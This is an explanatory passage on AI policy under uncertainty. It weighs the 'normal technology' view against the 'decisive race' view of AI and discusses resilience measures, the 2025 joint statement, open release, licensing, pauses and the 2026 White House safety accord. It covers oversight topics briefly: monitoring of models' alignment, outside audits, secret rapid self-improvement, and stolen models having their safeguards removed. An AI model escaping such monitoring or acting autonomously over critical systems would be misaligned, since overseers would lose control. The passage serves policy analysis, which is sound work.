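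Restricting AI models to a few companies would create single points of failure. If thousands of products rely on the same model, one flaw exposes all of them, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows. Researchers outside those companies would lose the deep access they need to study safety. Publishing models for anyone to download avoids these problems, but it could put a dangerous system beyond anyone's control.

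In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor add that the two views are complete accounts of how technology affects society, and that mixing them can produce an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". They expect that if their own view is wrong, it will be entirely wrong. This is a good reason not to invent a theory halfway between the two, but a government can still think that one of them is right without knowing which, and look for policies that do tolerably well under both.

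### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative is resilience, which means acting before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage and recover. They divide the measures into four groups:

- Protecting institutions that AI may weaken, such as a free press and fair labor markets.
- Building the knowledge and skills that good policy requires, through research on risks, transparency rules and technical experts in government.
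- Setting up defenses that help whatever AI turns out to be, such as early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.
- Spreading AI widely, through competition, open models and several regulators instead of one.

"AI as Normal Technology" calls its first three groups of policies "no regret" because they would help in any future. It acknowledges that spreading AI widely could make a superintelligence harder to control, but recommends doing so cautiously for now and being ready to change course.

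That recommendation depends on a judgment of likelihood, even though it gives no number, because it makes sense only if AI is probably ordinary or if people will get enough warning to change course. An open model can't be recalled once thousands of people have copied it. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that restrictions are also hard to undo, because the companies they protect will lobby to keep them. But comparing these two mistakes still requires some idea of how likely each one is.

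Choosing which dangers to prepare for requires similar judgments. Narayanan and Kapoor remark in their essay on probabilities that governments have to prioritize and don't worry much about alien invasions. There is no record of past alien invasions either, so governments give the danger low priority because they judge it very unlikely. A lack of data alone is therefore no reason to give a danger low priority, as the AI Futures Project also objected.

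Resilience is still useful to someone who gives both views some credence, because it doesn't require an exact probability for every decision. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to make gathering evidence a main goal of AI policy. They point out that researchers know very little about how criminals use AI, and they plan to turn their tests of AI agents into an early warning system.

In the example with three policies, such evidence is worth most when it would change what the country does. If AI is 20% likely to be decisive, learning the truth for certain would gain the country only 0.8 points, because alignment work requires so little that the country would do it anyway. If the rival had an 80% chance of joining a pause, the same knowledge would be worth 4 points, because the country would pause only if it learned that AI was decisive.

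### The joint statement of November 2025

Some people with opposite expectations about AI have agreed on a list of policies. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, where participants from both sides looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find hardly any. Even the AI 2027 researchers think AI will be a normal technology until somebody builds "strong AGI", for which their median dates at the time were 2030, 2033 and 2035.

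Both sides agreed that alignment is unsolved. They wanted developers to disclose their safety measures and independent auditors to evaluate models during and after training. They supported stronger protection for whistleblowers and legal protection for outside safety researchers. They thought current AI should not autonomously control critical systems such as data centers, nuclear weapons or government decisions. They also agreed that spreading AI through the economy was generally good, partly because defenders could use AI against cyberattacks.

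Both sides agreed that rapid AI improvement in secret would be dangerous, and that governments should watch for it. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that self-improvement will lead to superintelligence, but secrecy would keep outsiders from finding out whether they are right. Information about capabilities, safety incidents and alignment methods is therefore valuable to both sides.

Kapoor and colleagues jointly forecast that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. That forecast now looks wrong, because AI proved famous mathematical conjectures in 2026. Their forecast that AI might still fail at simple errands, such as booking a flight, could hold until the end of 2029. The policies they agreed on don't depend on either forecast. If anything, faster progress makes auditing and disclosure more urgent.

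The statement leaves the hardest choices open. Its signatories agree that governments should watch for a secret takeoff, but they don't agree on what to do if governments find one.

### Measures that suit both classifications

| Measure | Effect if AI is ordinary | Effect if AI is decisive |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Regulators and customers learn about faulty products | Developers and governments get warnings before they build or approve stronger models |
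| Outside audits | Customers can better judge which products to trust | Governments learn about dangerous progress inside companies |
| Security of model weights | Criminals can't steal a model and remove its safeguards | Rivals can't steal the leader's advantage |
| Open release | Spreads power and makes research easier | Nobody can recall a dangerous model |
| Licensing | May protect large companies from competitors | Lets a government stop a dangerous model |
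| Pause | Delays benefits | May prevent a catastrophe if rivals pause too |

Incident reporting, audits and security are useful under either classification, though they can be done badly. A company might use security as an excuse to shut out independent researchers, and a detailed report of a new kind of attack could help criminals. These problems affect how a government should design the measures more than whether it should adopt them.

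Open release is easier to judge for some models than for others. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor mention "marginal risk", the danger a model adds to what people can already do without it. A model no more capable than those already available for download adds little danger even if AI is decisive. The two views conflict mainly over open models at the frontier.

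The United States has already tried something like licensing. In June 2026, the government used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market, then worked with the company to strengthen security before the models returned (Fortune, 2026). The Center for American Progress, a think tank, calls this use of export controls unprecedented. The power to stop a release could be vital if AI is decisive, but officials could use it to favor some companies over others if AI is ordinary.

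In August the administration finished a voluntary framework for reviewing new models but didn't publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling". There may be national security reasons to keep parts of the framework secret, but outsiders can't tell whether secret rules are too strict or too weak, which is a problem whichever classification is right.

A government that isn't ready to pause AI development can still prepare to. The Institute for Progress recommends research and prizes for ways to verify what AI hardware is doing, and a data center whose activities inspectors could fully verify. These measures would waste some money if AI is ordinary, but could make a rival more willing to join a pause if AI is decisive. Whether pausing is worthwhile depends more on that willingness than on any other assumption. The institute also wants tighter controls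 on chipmaking equipment to extend the American lead. Those controls are more divisive because Narayanan and Kapoor count such restrictions among the policies that concentrate power.

### The White House accord

President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Most of its measures make sense whether AI is an ordinary technology or a decisive race. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and an internal team should check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor should then assess the controls, and an independent committee of the board should oversee the whole system and make sure the company fixes any problems.

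These modest demands help explain why people with very different aims could support the accord. Trump wants to win the race and told the companies to police themselves. Amodei, who wants to slow frontier development, also signed but called it only "a start", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

On December 3, the administration and the companies set dates for carrying it out. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, give the same schedule:

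| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards in place, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The accord creates no new legal duties, although Trump called it "morally binding" and the text leaves room for later laws. If AI is an ordinary technology, a voluntary system may be a reasonable start, since customers and courts can also punish a careless company. Such a system is much weaker if AI is a decisive race, because a company that expects to win everything has the most reason to ignore a promise. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work, so a company could hire its auditor on time and release several new models before the first audit is complete.
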